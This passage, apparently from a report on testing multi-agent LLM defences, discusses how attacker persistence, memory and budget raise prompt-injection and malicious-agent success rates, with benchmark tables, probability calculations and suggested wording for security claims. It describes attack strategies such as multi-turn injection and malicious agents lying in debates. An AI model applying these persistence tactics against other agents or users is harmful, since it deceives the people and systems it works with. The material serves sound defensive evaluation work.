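A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no successes. The rates were still rising at round 15, so the rates in the last row are not upper limits. Which of Opus and GPT-5.4 looks more secure depends on the row, but the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Those figures include 13 more successes, which matches the number of contests that had stopped early on a result that doesn't meet the final definition of success.

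The attacker's memory accounted for much of the increase. On three tasks, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could read their earlier attempts and the responses, and never succeeded when they could not. In another experiment, attackers succeeded less often when the defender remembered earlier rounds (31% of contests) than when it forgot them (57%).

The defender in this benchmark forgets between rounds, whereas benign agents in a debate normally remember what a malicious agent has already tried. Each round is therefore more like a new debate than the next round of the same one. A report on a group should give two budgets, the number of messages per debate and the number of debates, and state what each side remembers between debates.

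*AgentLAB* likewise separates the number of turns in which the attacker can plant text from the number of times it can revise the text within a turn. Both helped the attacker, but extra turns helped more. When the attacker tried to add a harmful task to GPT-4o's work, its success rate reached about 80% with five turns. Jiang and colleagues also compared this attack with a standard one that uses a single message:

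| Agent's model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% |

The two attacks also differ in method, so the extra turns may not explain the whole gap. But because the gap ranges from zero to 36 points, a tester can't add a standard correction for persistence to a single-attempt result.

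Longer attacks remain largely untested. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, although the planted memories in *AgentLAB* come close. No test described here gives a malicious agent the budget to spend weeks earning a group's trust before it lies.

### Two calculations

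Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attacker has 50 attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so a calculation from the first-attempt success rate can overestimate or underestimate success over many attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite results that Anthropic reported for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which prompt injections hijacked in 4.7% of coding cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual figures are lower, probably because some cases are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*,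 attackers succeeded in 0.3% of contests in the first round, which would give less than 5% after 15 independent rounds. The actual figure was 11.4%, because the attackers learned from their failures. A curve measured over repeated attempts accounts for both effects.

The other calculation is the one behind the limit of 3/n for a test in which all n attempts fail. With 100 independent trials, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which 100 failures in a row have a probability of 5%:

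(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

So the true rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have a probability of 1 − √0.05, or about 78%, of succeeding at least once. The trials also have to be independent. A hundred debates about the same ten questions provide less information than debates about a hundred different questions.

The limit of 3% applies only to the attack that the tester tried. In the task with forged reviewers' scores, Jain and colleagues ran 20 contests against Gemini with each attacking model. GPT-5.4 never succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate has an upper bound of 16%. Opus succeeded in 11 of the 20 contests and a second copy of Gemini in 15. The interval for GPT-5.4 was a sound estimate of that model's success rate but gave no information about the other attackers.

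### Wording for each kind of evidence

A claim should name the attacker and the budget along with the result. These wordings fit the kinds of evidence described above:

- Simulated faults: "With one agent making errors of this kind, the group's accuracy fell by 5 points."
- A fixed attack that failed: "The defence stopped these 200 attacks, which we did not adapt to it."
- A fixed attack that succeeded: "The defence fails under this threat model."
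- An attack tuned without the defence that failed: "An attacker trained on the undefended group did not beat the defence. We did not retrain it."
- A defence-adaptive attack with limited success: "An attacker that knew the defence and had 500 attempts per question succeeded on 12% of questions. The rate was still rising when we stopped."
- No successes: "This attack failed in 100 independent trials, so its success rate per trial is probably below 3%. Other attacks may do better."
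- A proof or an exhaustive search: "No attack that this threat model allows can reduce accuracy on these questions below 60%."
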